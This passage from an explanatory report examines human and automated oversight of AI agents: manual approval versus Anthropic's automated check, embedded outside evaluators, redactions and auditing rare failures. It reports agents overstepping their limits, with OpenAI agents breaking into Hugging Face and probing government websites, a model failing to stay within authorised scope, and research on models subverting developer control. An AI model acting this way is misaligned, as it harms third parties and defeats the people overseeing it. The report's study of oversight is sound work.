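The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89 per cent. Using both would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

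Anthropic sells the product and gains if agents run longer without interruption, so it has an interest in this result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have harmed them. The experiment also has no reported rate of false alarms, and a check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. But these objections could not easily reverse a gap as large as the one between 14 and 89 per cent.

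Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm was also graded by a model.

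Independent surveys have found similar results, although they rely on developers' own reports. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

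Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

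Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of a time-saving tool.

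### More actions than reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. One decision by the company replaced many decisions by individual users, much as Kentucky's legislature changed the default for bail. Users can still choose manual approval, and the agent returns to it after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

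The number of actions explains much of the pressure to make this change. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks on them when he needs to. If four agents each sent one request a minute and he spent ten seconds on each request, he would spend 40 seconds of every minute approving requests. The numbers can be far larger inside AI laboratories. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in a single cybersecurity evaluation in July. If each had sent one request a minute, giving every request ten seconds would have taken 200 people working without a break.

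Each person is also producing more work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR polled and interviewed Anthropic staff, and that those using the company's strongest internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. Informal polls are a poor measure of productivity, and the real figure may be much lower. But even doubled output would halve the share of the work a person could check in the same time.

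Writing rules in advance does not necessarily prevent agents from overreaching. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had to decide on actions as they came up, which they had been trying to avoid. The evidence from coding agents therefore favours an automated check that someone has tested over many cases, but gives little support to rules in general.

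### Who decides on training and release

An automated check limits what a model does once someone is using it. The developer decides whether to build the model and who may use it.

| Decision | Who decides | On what evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release after testing | The company | Its own tests and, in some cases, outside testers' | Whatever the company or the testers publish |
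| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Internal tests | Press reports |
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI | Its investigations of its own incidents | Company statements and any outside investigation |
| Outside evaluators' findings | The evaluators, though the company decides what to do about them | Internal data, models and interviews with staff | Published reports, after redactions |

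Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a strong form of system-level oversight, since the company stopped a product before the public could use it. But the company judged its own model by its own tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied a fixed standard or would apply the same one to the next model.

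OpenAI also paused some of its training in August, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the July evaluation. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press reports differ on what prompted the second pause. The Press Trust of India pointed to an incident in a training run on 20 September, and the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

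Tests shortly before release also come too late for some risks. The British evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. As an evaluator, Apollo Research benefits if companies agree, but METR's findings at Anthropic support the point. The models speeding up the company's research were unreleased ones that its own staff used, so a rule that applies only at release would not cover them.

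### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons and needs approval to publish.

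OpenAI's first arrangements, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November, are narrower. It gave METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a defined task each. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months examining whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts them, they must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

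*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, which they cannot tell from New York City's hiring audits when an employer publishes nothing.

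The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other staff may now hesitate to speak to evaluators.

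Funding is another problem for evaluators' independence. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. Anthropic lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, but both it and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

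### What METR found and could not publish

METR's first major reports on Anthropic in this period came from an 11-week assessment that ended in late October. They show that an outsider with enough access can reach a different conclusion from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's public August report that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, and concluded that the August report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

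Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and state where they relied on removed material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

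The second reason is partly convincing, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself increase the risk. But the public then has to trust METR instead of the company. That is an improvement if METR is independent, but METR can only publish, and Anthropic alone decides whether crossing the threshold leads to a pause.

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. How much these audits can find will depend on who selects and pays the auditors and what the auditors may see. New York City's law is weak on these points.

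### Rare failures and averages

Auditors of a bail tool have thousands of similar cases, with recorded outcomes for the people released. Misconduct is common enough for them to detect a difference of two or three percentage points between a judge and a score.

Serious failures by agents are much rarer, and their consequences vary far more. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 sessions, and the company tests it in 10,000 sessions before release. There is about a 90 per cent chance that no disaster occurs in the test. If an update made disasters five times as common, the same test would still produce none about 60 per cent of the time. With users running a million sessions a month, the update would raise the expected number of disasters per month from 10 to 50.

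If the update also cut minor errors from 5 per cent of sessions to 4 per cent, the overall failure rate would actually fall by about a fifth, and a manager who looked only at that rate would approve the release. Counting failures by severity, as Anthropic did in its review of flagged sessions, would help only once enough severe failures had happened to count.

Copies of a model may also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas one defendant missing court is little evidence about whether the next will. METR found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents in the July evaluation had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could count that as 700 failures or as one, but neither number gives a useful rate for predicting the next incident.

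Agents' actions often lack a recorded outcome too. A court eventually learns whether a released defendant came back, but a leaked password may go unnoticed for months. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Outside evaluators can therefore contribute more by reading the records of single incidents and interviewing the people involved than by calculating an average. Planted errors also provide evidence, as in Anthropic's experiment with the testers, because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. But a test can only contain the kinds of error its designers thought of.

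### Actions that still need a person

Rare and severe failures are the best argument for keeping human approval of some single actions. If an action is irreversible, a company cannot wait to learn from a hundred failures before correcting the system. People who work with agents tend to agree. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. More than half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer. Anthropic presents evidence against manual approval but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The engineer with several sessions open goes back to reviewing one item at a time when the work affects other teams.

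Requiring approval only for a list of irreversible actions also makes the work manageable. A developer who gets 400 requests a day and gives each ten seconds spends over an hour on them. If only four of the 400 are irreversible, she could spend five minutes on each of those and finish in 20 minutes.

Fewer requests would not be enough, because the testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. The developer would also need something she can judge. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, though this may be because careful people do both. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools show whether an action can be undone and not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

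Someone also has to sort the four irreversible actions from the other 396. If software does the sorting, the developer never sees an irreversible action that it wrongly classes as routine, so the sorting needs its own audit. METR has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring systems again, after an earlier exercise that looked for their weak points.
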